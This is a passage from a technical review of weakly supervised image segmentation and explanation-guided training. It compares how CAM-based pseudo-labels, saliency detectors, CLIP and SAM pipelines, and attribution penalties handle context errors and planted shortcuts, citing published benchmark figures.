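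*Railroad is not a Train* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports mIoU scores for the early steps on VOC's training photographs. Raw CAMs score 48.0%, and refining them with AffinityNet raises this to 58.1%. SEAM, a variant of CAM that trains the classifier to cover whole objects, scores 55.4% before this refinement and 63.6% after it. Liu and colleagues (2021), in their work on noisy annotations, trained a segmentation network on SEAM's masks, and it scored 64.5% on the validation photographs. *Separate and Conquer* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists 80.8% for a network with the same backbone trained on outlines drawn by people.

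The student therefore did about as well as its labels, and 16 points worse than a similar network trained on human outlines. The comparison with the labels is rough, because the labels and the student were scored on different photographs. But if most of the label errors had averaged out, the student would have come much closer to 80.8%.

### Partial objects, loose edges and rails

CAM labels often cover only part of an object, have vague edges, and include context such as the rails under a train.

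Lee and colleagues compared the borders of pseudo-masks with human-drawn boundaries. CAM found 22.3% of the true boundary, and 35.8% of the boundary it drew was correct, for an F1 score of 27.5%.

For the context error, they used a version of the dataset in which people had also labelled the surroundings, such as water and rails. Let $FP_{k,c}$ be the number of pixels of background type $k$ that a method wrongly marks as object $c$, and $TP_c$ the number of pixels of $c$ that it marks correctly. The confusion ratio is

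$$m_{k,c} = \frac{FP_{k,c}}{TP_c}$$

| Method | Water marked as boat | Rails marked as train | Platform marked as train | IoU for trains (rails test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 52.9% |
| SEAM | 1.13 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 48.6% |
| SGAN | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 48.8% |
| EPS (Lee and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 78.1% |

SEAM's ratio of 1.13 means it marked more water than actual boat as boat. Its confusion ratios are all higher than those of plain CAM, because expanding a map to cover the whole object also expands it onto whatever is next to the object. Lee and colleagues point out that CAM partly avoids the context error only because it marks so little. SGAN, which also uses outlines from an outside model, has the same ratios as EPS but a far lower IoU, so a low confusion ratio does not guarantee a good mask.

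The confusion ratio also doesn't give the share of rail pixels that are mislabelled, because it divides by train pixels. That share matters most for inheritance, since the student in the thousand-pixel example copied the rail error if more than half of the rail pixels carried the wrong label. With 300 correctly marked train pixels, a ratio of 0.24 would mean 72 mislabelled rail pixels, which is 72% of the rail pixels if there are 100 and about 14% if there are 500.

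Newer networks still mark the surroundings as part of the object. Yang and colleagues compared SeCo, their method from *Separate and Conquer*, with two other transformer-based methods, AFA and ToCo. Their confusion ratio counts every false positive, not only those on rails, so it isn't comparable with the values in the table. For trains, the ratio was 0.63 with AFA, 0.75 with ToCo and 0.54 with SeCo. Over all classes, the ratios were 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, respectively.

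By this definition, a ratio of $r$ limits the IoU to $1/(1+r)$, so SeCo's ratio of 0.54 allows at most 65%. Its IoU for trains was 62.2%, so nearly all of the loss came from marking areas outside the trains rather than missing parts of them. These figures describe the final networks on new photographs, so the error is present in the student as well as in its labels. It is less clear how much of the error comes from the labels, because the comparison has no confusion ratio for a network trained on human outlines.

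Average scores can hide the problem. ToCo has a higher mIoU than AFA (71.1% against 66.0%), but on boats its confusion ratio is 1.11, against 0.42 for AFA, and its IoU is 21 points lower.

### Borrowing outlines from another model

Lee and colleagues reduce the context error with a saliency detector, a separate network that marks whatever stands out in a photograph without identifying it. Its saliency maps predict which parts of the picture stand out, whereas those of Simonyan and colleagues explain a classifier. The default detector was trained on outlines drawn by people for another dataset.

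In their method, EPS, the classifier produces a map for each object class and one more for the background. The object maps together form a foreground map $M_{fg}$. EPS combines this with the background map $M_{bg}$ to make its own estimate of the saliency map:

$$\hat M_s = \tfrac12 M_{fg} + \tfrac12\,(1 - M_{bg})$$

Training then penalises the squared difference between this estimate and the detector's map, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong image labels. The detector normally leaves rails out of its map, so the classifier lowers its penalty by moving rails from the train map to the background map. Boundary F1 rose to 65.9%, and the pseudo-masks reached an mIoU of 69.4% without refinement.

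However, the detector often misses objects that are not prominent, such as small people near a train. Lee and colleagues attribute this systematic error to the detector's training data and warn that it may carry over to their model. A classifier trained to match the detector's map would learn to treat such people as background.

They deal with this by checking how far the two models agree. Let $B_i$ be the area that the classifier marks for class $i$, and $B_s$ the area that the detector marks. A class counts as foreground only if

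$$\frac{|B_i \cap B_s|}{|B_i|} > 0.4$$

Otherwise, EPS moves that class's map to the background side of the formula. The classifier can then keep marking the person while its estimate still matches the detector's map.

Lee and colleagues also tested simpler rules. When every object class counted as foreground, the pseudo-masks scored 66.5%, with the losses concentrated in sofas, chairs and dining tables. Manually treating such classes as background gave 67.9%, and the overlap rule gave 69.4%. Allowing for the detector's bias therefore raised the score by 2.9 points. Only the handling of the detector's map changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that an outside model's errors pass into the labels.

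The overlap rule catches an error only where the classifier and the detector disagree. If both mark the rails, or both miss a chair, nothing changes. The rule can also treat the wrong model as mistaken. If the classifier's map of a boat covers mostly water, less than 40% of it may overlap with the detector's outline of the boat, and EPS then discards the outline that would have corrected the map.

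The choice of detector also affected the final network's score on VOC's validation photographs, which was 71.0% with the default detector, 70.0% with an older one, and 68.8% with one trained without human outlines.

### Correct at first, then wrong

Liu and colleagues also measured when segmentation networks correct the errors in their labels and when they memorise them. They looked only at the set $W$ of pixels whose training label was wrong, and measured two overlaps as training went on:

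$$\mathrm{IoU}_{el} = \mathrm{IoU}(\text{output},\ \text{truth}) \text{ on } W, \qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{m} = \mathrm{IoU}(\text{output},\ \text{wrong labels}) \text{ on } W$$

The subscripts stand for early learning and memorization. $\mathrm{IoU}_{el}$ rises at first, as the network marks these pixels correctly despite their labels, and then falls. $\mathrm{IoU}_{m}$ keeps rising as the network learns the wrong labels. For example, SEAM's masks leave out the bodies of some dogs and cats and the upper half of a bus. The segmentation network included these parts early in training but later left them out.

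An obvious remedy is to stop at the peak, but the peak comes at a different time for each class. Someone who has only the pseudo-masks can't see it either, since computing $\mathrm{IoU}_{el}$ requires the truth. Liu and colleagues therefore use a sign that doesn't require it. For each class, they track the overlap between the network's output and its own flawed training labels, which rises quickly during early learning and slowly during memorization. They fit the curve

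$$f(t) = a\left(1 - e^{-b\,t^{c}}\right)$$

to this overlap, where $t$ is training time, and start to correct the class when

$$\frac{|f'(1) - f'(t)|}{|f'(1)|} > 0.9$$

which means, roughly, that the curve has slowed to less than a tenth of its initial speed. From then on, the network's prediction replaces the label wherever its confidence exceeds 0.8. To make these predictions more reliable, the method averages them over three sizes of the same image and adds a loss that penalises disagreement between the sizes.

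The full method, called ADELE, raised the score on VOC's validation photographs from 64.5% to 69.3% with SEAM's masks and from 61.7% to 64.8% with AffinityNet's. Only part of the gain comes from correcting labels. With SEAM's masks, the averaging and the extra loss raised the score to 66.7% without label correction, and adding it brought the score to 69.3%.

The gain also varied greatly between classes:

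| Class | SEAM | SEAM with ADELE |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 40.4% | 67.1% |
| Bus | 78.9% | 88.8% |
| Train | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| Dining table | 48.1% | 44.6% |
| Chair | 29.1% | 26.6% |

Boats and trains both suffer from context errors, but boats improved by 27 points while trains got slightly worse. A likely reason is that water also appears in photographs without boats, where it is labeled "background", while rails seldom appear without a train. The network would have seen many correct labels for water and few for rails. This explanation fits the majority vote in the theory, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

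They report that the method fails on what they call highly structured errors. Bicycle masks cover the gaps in the frame as well as the frame, and some masks consistently label chairs as sofas. In such cases the network may not be right at any stage of training, because the labels don't contain enough information to correct the error.

### Later methods under equal conditions

Much of the research since CAM has tried to produce better maps. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the later methods were in fact better. Published accuracy on one dataset of bird photographs had risen from 49.4% with CAM to 62.3% with a later method, but the papers differed in which networks they used, how they chose settings, and how much human annotation they used to choose them.

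Choe and colleagues compared CAM with five later methods that also produce maps, using three network designs and three datasets (ImageNet, the CUB bird dataset and OpenImages). They tuned every method on the same small set of annotated photographs, trying 30 random combinations of settings for each. Their scores do not depend on a fixed cut-off between object and background.

| | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Average |
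|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| CutMix, the best of the five on average | 62.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| Network that trained on the tuning annotations | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
| Blob in the centre of every picture | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |

None of the five methods beat CAM on average. In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), two of them beat it by 0.1 and 0.2 points. That version used a different box score and picked each method's best moment during training, a practice the team later rejected because such peaks are mostly noise. The safest reading is that the methods are about equal.

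The choice of cut-off explains part of the apparent progress. Many papers drew a box around everything above a fixed fraction of the map's highest score, often 20%. CAM gives a duck's face a very high score and its body a low one, so a fixed cut-off can make the box too small. Some later methods spread the scores more evenly and get a larger box at the same cut-off, but CAM does about as well when each method uses its own best cut-off.

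Some papers had also tuned their settings on the test photographs, so human outlines had influenced methods that supposedly used only image labels. Choe and colleagues call this implicit full supervision, and argue that some of it is unavoidable. They therefore tried training on the same annotations directly, which beat CAM by nearly 8 points on average. One annotated photograph per class was enough to beat CAM on CUB and OpenImages, and three were enough on ImageNet. CUB is an easy case for this approach, since all 200 classes are birds and a network can learn the outline of a bird from any of them.

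The result weakens the argument that heat-map labels save money. A team needs some human outlines to choose the settings and notice systematic errors, and it may do better by training on those outlines. But the comparison covers only unrefined maps from methods published up to about 2019, not refined maps or segmentation networks trained on the maps.

Choe and colleagues also tested methods designed to explain classifiers rather than to find objects. On OpenImages, plain input gradients scored 54.8, integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a series of dimmed copies of the picture, scored 57.5, and CAM scored 60.5. These scores don't show which map explains the classifier most faithfully, but a pipeline that selects methods by their mask scores would use CAM.

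### Why image labels do not determine the mask

Choe and colleagues also prove that even a perfect classifier may not be enough. They treat a photograph as a collection of patches, each showing one thing, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, or water. The ideal map gives each patch the probability that a photograph containing it has the label "duck". A cut-off then separates object from background, and it can do so without error only if every part of the duck scores at least as high as everything in the background. For feet and water, this means

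$$\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})} \ge 1$$

Suppose a dataset's duck photographs contain 10 patches of feet and 300 of water, and its other photographs contain 10 patches of similar-looking goose feet and 100 of water. The probability that a patch comes from a duck photograph is then 0.5 (10/20) for feet and 0.75 (300/400) for water. Any cut-off low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

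In this dataset, water is better evidence of a duck than feet are. As with the copyright tag, neither a better explanation method nor more photographs of the same kind would help.

Adding duck-free pictures with 500 more patches of water would lower the probability for water to 300/900, or 0.33, and a cut-off of 0.4 would then separate the two. Choe and colleagues recommend collecting such pictures. For trains, these would be photographs of empty tracks.

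The proof applies to maps that score each patch by this probability. A method can avoid the limit by using information that the image labels lack, such as outlines from a saliency detector. Most recent progress has come from such information.

### CLIP and SAM as sources of labels

Recent pipelines get much of this information from two large pretrained models. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, can score how well an image patch matches a class name. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), trained on a billion masks, outlines whatever a point or box indicates but doesn't name it.

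*DiCLIP* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines CLIP with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (Colamonaco, Florea and Maene, 2026) fine-tunes SAM with hand-drawn boxes and scribbles, plus general rules such as "labels should change only at visible edges". Its comparison also includes DHR, a 2024 method that starts from image labels. The table shows validation scores and, where available, the score of a comparable network trained on human outlines.

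| Method | Human labels | VOC | VOC, comparable network with human outlines | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPS (2021) | image labels | 70.9% | 77.7% | 35.7% |
| SeCo (2024) | image labels | 74.0% | 82.3% | 46.7% |
| DiCLIP (2026) | image labels | 78.8% | 82.3% | 48.7% |
| DHR (2024) | image labels | 82.3% | 86.0% | – |
| Colamonaco and colleagues (2026) | boxes and scribbles | 88.6% | 86.0% | – |

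On VOC, the gap between networks trained on image labels and those trained on human outlines has shrunk to about four points. DiCLIP is only roughly matched to its comparison network, because the two use different decoders. EPS used a smaller network on COCO than on VOC, so comparing later COCO results with its score overstates the progress since then.

The result in the last row is higher than the one with human outlines, and Colamonaco and colleagues suggest that errors in the human outlines are part of the reason. In some training photographs, their pseudo-masks follow thin structures that the annotators left out or drew coarsely. Here, machine-made labels worked better than human ones. But people had supplied a box and a scribble to mark where each object was, so the result doesn't show that heat maps could have done the same.

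Their figures for SAM also show that the kind of error matters more than the amount. When SAM received human boxes, its masks agreed with the human outlines at 91.5% mIoU. A segmentation network trained on these masks scored 76.3%, and the same design trained on human outlines scored 76.4%, so the imperfect labels made almost no difference. The remaining errors in the masks are probably small disagreements along edges that vary from picture to picture. When SAM received only points, its masks scored 71.7% and the network 69.0%. A single point can leave it unclear whether someone means a person or a shirt, and drawing outlines more accurately doesn't resolve that ambiguity.

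When only image labels are available, SAM needs a prompt from another source to locate the object. Masks from one such pipeline scored 61.9% and masks from another scored 88.3%, so the result depends heavily on how a pipeline turns a label into a prompt. If the prompt comes from a heat map that covers the rails, SAM may outline the rails very neatly. The mask would then look more trustworthy than the blurred heat map used to make it, and a reviewer might be less likely to question it.

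CLIP seems to reduce some context errors. Yang and colleagues list confusion ratios by class for the DiCLIP paper's comparison, again counting all false positives. These are the ratios on photographs with only one kind of object:

| Method | Uses CLIP | Train | Sofa | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToCo | no | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| SeCo | no | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| MoRe | no | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
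| WeakCLIP | yes | 0.13 | 0.65 | 2.27 |
| WeCLIP | yes | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| DiCLIP | yes | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The three methods that use CLIP do far better on trains, possibly because captions sometimes mention tracks without a train, which VOC's labels cannot do. But all three do worse on sofas than the methods above them in the table, and WeakCLIP marks more than two wrong pixels as plant for every correct one. The methods differ in many other ways, so the table can't prove that CLIP causes either change, but it does suggest that CLIP replaces some errors with others. On photographs with several kinds of object, the pattern for sofas is less clear, and WeakCLIP does as well as SeCo.

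Errors from a pretrained model are also harder to trace. Someone who suspects that a copyright tag caused an error can look through VOC's 10,582 training photographs, but nobody can look through CLIP's 400 million captioned images. DiCLIP's labels also pass through several models. Stable Diffusion generates 50 images of each class, CLIP's maps mark the object in them, and features from the marked areas serve as a reference for finding objects in real photographs. If Stable Diffusion always generated trains on rails, and CLIP's maps included the rails, the reference features for "train" would include rails. The low ratio for trains suggests that this rarely happens, but it could happen with a class or background that nobody has checked.

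SAM can fail on images unlike those it was trained on. A medical version of SAM reached a Dice score of only 47.7% on retinal scans when Colamonaco and colleagues gave it loosely drawn boxes.

### Maps and masks that train each other

In the five-step pipeline, errors pass only from the classifier to the segmentation network. Many newer methods train both at once on a shared encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. The maps supply the masks, training on the masks changes the features, and the features produce the next maps, so an error can reinforce itself. For example, if the maps label rails as part of a train, training makes the features of rails and trains more alike, and the next maps are more likely to repeat the mistake.

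SeCo works this way but includes a safeguard. It cuts each photograph into small patches and uses the maps to tag each patch with a class. It then trains the network to give patches similar features if their tags match and different features if they don't. To catch wrong tags, it compares each patch with stored patches that have the same tag, and discards the tag if the patch differs too much from them. Yang and colleagues found that this check raised the final score from 72.4% to 74.0%.

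The check relies on most tags being correct. A patch of rails stands out among patches of train, but not if most of the stored "train" patches also show rails. This may be one reason SeCo's confusion ratio for trains stayed at more than twice its average. The ratio was still lower than in the two earlier methods, which also train maps and masks together, so this kind of loop does not necessarily make the error worse.

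ADELE is also a loop, because the network trains on labels it has corrected itself. Its results depend strongly on when the correction starts. Liu and colleagues tested this on CT scans with organ outlines they had randomly shrunk or enlarged. The network scored 62.6% without correction, 71.1% when the correction of each class started at its own time, and 40.7% when all classes started together. In a separate test, correcting from the beginning gave 58.5%. If correction starts before the network has learned a class, the network replaces good labels with bad ones and then trains on them.

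DiCLIP limits the feedback by freezing CLIP and Stable Diffusion during training. The segmentation network's mistakes therefore can't change the features used to make the maps, but any errors already in CLIP remain in those features.

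## Experiments that plant a shortcut and then correct the explanation

Explanation-guided training penalises a classifier during training whenever its heat map highlights the wrong part of a picture. It tries to repair the classifier itself, whereas most localization pipelines repair the heat map afterwards. If this works, the corrected maps should also be safer labels for another model. But the classifier can also lower the penalty by learning to produce a different map while still using the shortcut. To check, researchers plant a shortcut in the training pictures, then remove it or attach it to another class and see whether the classifier's answers change.

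### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the loss that much of the later work builds on. Someone first marks what should not matter in each picture: $a_d$ is 1 if pixel $d$ is irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. With $p_k$ for the predicted probability of class $k$, $p_c$ for that of the correct class and $\theta$ for the network's weights, the loss for a single picture is

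$$L = -\log p_c + \lambda_1\sum_d a_d\,g_d^2 + \lambda_2\,\|\theta\|^2, \qquad g_d = \sum_k \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x_d}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second is a squared input gradient, counted only at the marked pixels. It is computed from probabilities, so the network cannot lower it by adding the same function to every logit. The third term keeps the weights small, a standard way to limit overfitting.

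Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant areas rather than enlarge them in relevant ones. The gradient at a relevant pixel can rightly be small if the network is already sure of its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. The penalty therefore discourages the network from using areas marked irrelevant but doesn't teach it what to use instead.

The strength $\lambda_1$ is hard to set. Researchers normally choose such a setting by accuracy on validation data, but those pictures usually contain the same shortcut, so the highest-scoring network may be one that relies on it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size.

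Ross and colleagues' best-known test is Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depends on the digit in the training pictures but is random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test, while the same design scored 96% on the test when the digits had no squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to the level for digits without squares.

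They also tried the method without anyone marking the shortcut. They trained a network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, and trained another network with a penalty for relying on those pixels. One round was enough to recover normal accuracy on Decoy MNIST. Here one network's explanation is used to train the next, but as a list of pixels to avoid, so the first network's reliance on the shortcut helps correct the second. The method is not a complete solution, because a person still has to decide which network makes its predictions for the best reasons, and in the last round some networks started using the squares again.

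The method assumes, as Ross and colleagues state, that constraining a faithful explanation of a model's behaviour should also constrain the behaviour. An input gradient is faithful in the narrow sense that it gives the model's exact response to a tiny change in the input. Removing a grey square or a copyright tag is a large change, so the gradient may not predict its effect.

### Penalising the map or blanking the background

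Researchers can also use the same mask to blank out everything in the picture except the object. A network cannot use a tag in the corner of these copies, because the tag has been removed. A penalty on the map works only if the map accurately shows what the model uses, and blanking avoids this requirement by changing the picture directly.

Blanking can erase part of the object, because masks are often imprecise. Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty for this reason. A network trained only on blanked pictures may also fail on ordinary ones. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) trained a classifier on chest X-rays from which a second network had removed everything except the lungs. Its average F1 score was 0.645 on new X-rays prepared in the same way and 0.217 on whole X-rays. One way to avoid this is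 to train on both full and blanked pictures.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, give two reasons why a penalty on the map may not help. The map may be a poor proxy for what the network uses, and the gradients of the penalty and the label loss may pull the weights in opposite directions, which slows training or leads it to a bad solution. Their method instead trains the network on the labels in one step, and in the next adjusts a single added layer so that the internal features of the full picture resemble those of a masked copy.

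They tested this on drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, then showed the networks plain triangles and circles to see whether they had learned the shape of the head. After training on 100 drawings, networks scored 62.3% with labels alone, 60.6% with the gradient penalty and 81.3% with the two-step method. The advantage disappeared when networks trained on 1,000 drawings, with one class nine times as common as the other. All three methods then scored between 82% and 84%. These are toy problems, but the penalty didn't beat plain labels on most of them, which suggests that its success on Decoy MNIST doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks.

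### Three shortcuts, four objectives and four tests

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared the two approaches systematically. They pasted items of clothing from one dataset onto photographic backgrounds from another, and trained networks to name the item, with ten classes to choose from. They then planted one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the upper-left corner,
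- a type of background that tends to go with the item,
- a colour cast over the whole picture.

The cue matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of training pictures, depending on the version, compared with 10% by chance. Each version had 20,000 training pictures. The networks were a ResNet18 (a common convolutional design) trained from scratch and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) pretrained on ImageNet.

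Each of four objectives added one term to the ordinary classification loss, using a mask of the clothing:

| Objective | What the extra term penalises | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | wrong answers when only the item is visible | the picture |
| Uncertainty | confident answers when the item is covered | the picture |
| Invariance | attribution outside the item | the heat map |
| Alignment | a difference in direction between the heat map and the mask, treated as vectors | the heat map |

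Dembinsky and colleagues also combined all four. They tried five strengths for each term and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on pictures whose cues had been shuffled. A team with only biased data could not choose strengths this way, so the reported accuracy gains are probably somewhat optimistic for every objective.

They then ran four tests on the chosen networks. They measured accuracy on pictures with shuffled cues and calculated the foreground preference, $\Phi = A_{\text{item}} - A_{\text{cue}}$, where $A_{\text{item}}$ is accuracy when only the item is visible and $A_{\text{cue}}$ is accuracy when only the cue is visible. For plausibility, they used six explanation methods and measured the share of the total attribution that falls on the item. For faithfulness, they blanked pixels in order of their attribution and checked when the answer changed.

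Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Invariance and Alignment raised it by at most 1.6 points on average, although they moved up to 14 points more of the attribution onto the item. Accuracy rose most where the shortcut was strong and did not rise notably on pictures without one. Sufficiency also produced the most reliable shift in foreground preference. Uncertainty rarely helped, and the benefits of the four objectives did not add up when all four were combined.

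The heat maps also improved unevenly. Training had used plain input gradients, and the improvement was clearest in gradients and two methods derived from them. It was weaker and less consistent in three methods that estimate importance by hiding parts of the picture (occlusion, LIME and SHAP). So part of the apparent correction seems specific to the kind of map the networks were trained to produce. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this using Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

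The colour cast was the hardest shortcut to remove, because it covers the item as well as the background. If the background is blanked, the shirt is still tinted, and the network can still predict the class from the tint. Penalising attribution outside the shirt doesn't prevent this either, because a mask that only marks a location can't separate two kinds of evidence in the same pixels. Invariance and Alignment were closer to Sufficiency in this case, mainly because Sufficiency did less well.

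### Why a better model can have a less faithful map

The faithfulness test compares two orders of blanking. Let $T_i$ be 1 if the network keeps its answer after $i$ steps that start with the top-ranked pixels, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $B_i$ be the same for steps that start with the bottom-ranked ones. The score over $n$ steps is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(B_i - T_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

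The early steps carry the most weight. A good map scores high because removing its highest-ranked pixels soon changes the answer, while removing its lowest-ranked pixels leaves the answer unchanged.

With the coloured square at 95%, the combined objective raised accuracy on shuffled cues, made the networks rely more on the item and less on the square, and moved the maps onto the item, but the faithfulness score fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training changed the maps more than it changed the networks. Suppose the square still decides three answers in ten, but the corrected map ranks it last. Blanking the lowest-ranked pixels first then changes those three answers immediately, when the score counts changes most heavily. The uncorrected map had scored well because it pointed to the square, which the network did depend on.

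Sufficiency had a similar effect on backgrounds at 95%. Accuracy and foreground preference improved, while the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. Maps that moved too far explain this result less well, because Sufficiency never trains on the maps. Perhaps a network that uses a whole garment gives the same answer when any few pixels are removed, so there are smaller differences in importance for a pixel ranking to capture, but Dembinsky and colleagues did not test this.

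A network that relies entirely on a shortcut can therefore still get a high score, and a fall in the score doesn't mean that the network got worse. The test on isolated cues gives more information about the shortcut, but it requires knowing what the shortcut is.

### Giving networks the wrong cues on purpose

A rise in accuracy after training on human-marked regions does not prove that the regions mattered, because the extra loss may help for some other reason. Researchers can check by training on useless regions instead, as a medical trial uses a placebo.

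Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, did this for visual question answering, where a network answers questions about a picture. Such networks often guess from the question alone. The benchmark VQA-CP exposes this by giving each type of question a different mix of answers in training and in testing. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points by training networks to be more sensitive to the regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with other regions:

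| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.1% | 40.1% | – |
| relevant according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% | – |
| irrelevant according to people | 48.0% | 49.2% | that the network has to learn to look in the right place |
| random | 48.1% | 49.1% | that it needs any information from people |
| random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% | that it needs to look in a consistent place |

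The random regions matter because the "irrelevant" ones are the human scores turned upside down, so they still contain everything that people supplied.

Shrestha and colleagues suspected that the extra loss helps by making it harder to learn the training answers. With human cues, accuracy on the training data had fallen from 84.0% to 73.9% for HINT and 75.9% for SCR. They therefore tried a loss that uses no regions or gradients and pushes the scores of all answers towards zero. Applied to 1% of the training data, it reached 48.9% accuracy. On a version of the benchmark with the same mix of answers in training and testing, where guessing from the question works, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

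The human cues improved the maps somewhat. With them, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions in 30% of cases for HINT and 20% for SCR, both higher than with the placebo cues. But the better maps did not increase accuracy.

A later reply, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), argues that such tests underrate the approach. Many of the questions concern objects that are missing from the visual information the network receives, so it cannot use the right region. The training cues are also poor. In one dataset, the usual method of matching regions by position marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning marked 2.6. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that correct cues cannot help, but it doesn't show that correct cues caused the original gains, because random cues produced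 them too.

### Saliency as a red herring

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, asked whether networks with better maps also do better on new data, and found that they did on simple drawings with a planted marker. They then planted shortcuts in chest X-rays by choosing which patients to include. In the task of detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital collection and 10% from another. In the pneumonia task, 90% of the sick patients in the training data had X-rays taken from one direction. The test data reversed both patterns.

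They compared several ways of using a mask. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal features for a picture and for a copy with its background pixels shuffled. As a control, they trained a network only on the shuffled copies, with no penalty on its gradient maps. The table gives the AUC (the chance that a network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing) and the overlap (IoU) between the gradient map and the mask, averaged over ten runs.

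| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Right-for-the-right-reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The control shows that a network can generalise better without a better map. It had the highest AUC on hearts, although its maps were slightly worse than the ordinary network's and put more of their weight on the patient's shoulder. On pneumonia, ActDiff's AUC rose from 0.20 to 0.68 while its overlap fell. GradMask had the best pneumonia maps, and the shortcut no longer made its predictions systematically wrong, but they were no better than guessing.

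GradMask and the right-for-the-right-reasons loss look similar, and a short calculation may explain part of the difference between them. With two classes, if $p$ is the probability of "sick" and $z$ the difference between the logits, then

$$\nabla_x\big(\log p + \log(1-p)\big) = (1-2p)\,\nabla_x z$$

The right-for-the-right-reasons penalty therefore vanishes where the network is undecided ($p = 0.5$), however strongly the shortcut affects $z$. GradMask penalises $\nabla_x z$ directly.

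Correcting the network also lowered performance when Viviano and colleagues removed the planted correlation from the pneumonia data. The network with ordinary training scored 0.76, the one trained with ActDiff 0.60, and the one trained on shuffled copies 0.50.

The overlap in these results is a crude measure, because the heart mask was just a circle that excluded the edges of the picture and the pneumonia masks were boxes. The datasets were also small, and the team chose its settings using data with the reversed pattern, which would not normally be available. A shortcut can also lie inside the mask, since the direction of an X-ray changes how the lungs look as well as the shoulders. That would explain why moving attention to the lungs did not help much, and the tinted shirt posed the same problem.

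### How a network can clean its map and keep the shortcut

Grad-CAM scores the cells of an internal grid rather than pixels, which makes it easier than with input gradients for a network to satisfy the correction while still using the shortcut. Grad-CAM relies on what Bassi and colleagues, in their work on explanation distillation, call the feature alignment assumption, which is that each cell mostly contains information from the part of the picture directly beneath it. Ordinary training usually produces networks that meet this assumption, but the design doesn't enforce it, because each cell can draw on a much larger area.

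Suppose a triangle in the background predicts that a dog is a pug, and training penalises Grad-CAM scores outside the dog. The network can pass information about the triangle across the image, layer by layer, until it reaches a feature-map cell over the dog. That cell then raises the score for "pug", so Grad-CAM highlights the dog and the penalty stays low, even though the network still relies on the triangle. Bassi and colleagues call this "spurious mapping". Layer-wise relevance propagation is less vulnerable because it traces the score back through every layer to the pixels.

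A network can also hide a shortcut in the maps that nobody looks at. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a map usually explains only the winning class. Take a picture with a logit of 2 for "horse" and 3 for "cat", and suppose a tag lowers "cat" to 0. The tag changes the answer to "horse", but the "horse" logit is still 2, so its map shows nothing. One solution is to penalise the maps of all classes. Another is to explain

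$$\eta_c = \ln\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$$

where $P_c$ is the probability of class $c$. With two classes, this equals the difference between the logits, which the tag moves from −1 to 2, so the map for $\eta_c$ can show it.

ISNet, the method that Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli developed, penalises relevance propagation maps for every class. They trained it and several alternatives on photographs of three dog breeds, with a circle, square or triangle in the background to indicate the breed. They then tested the networks on photographs with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes that indicated the wrong breed. The scores are average F1:

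| Training | Same shapes | No shapes | Wrong shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM (GAIN) | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
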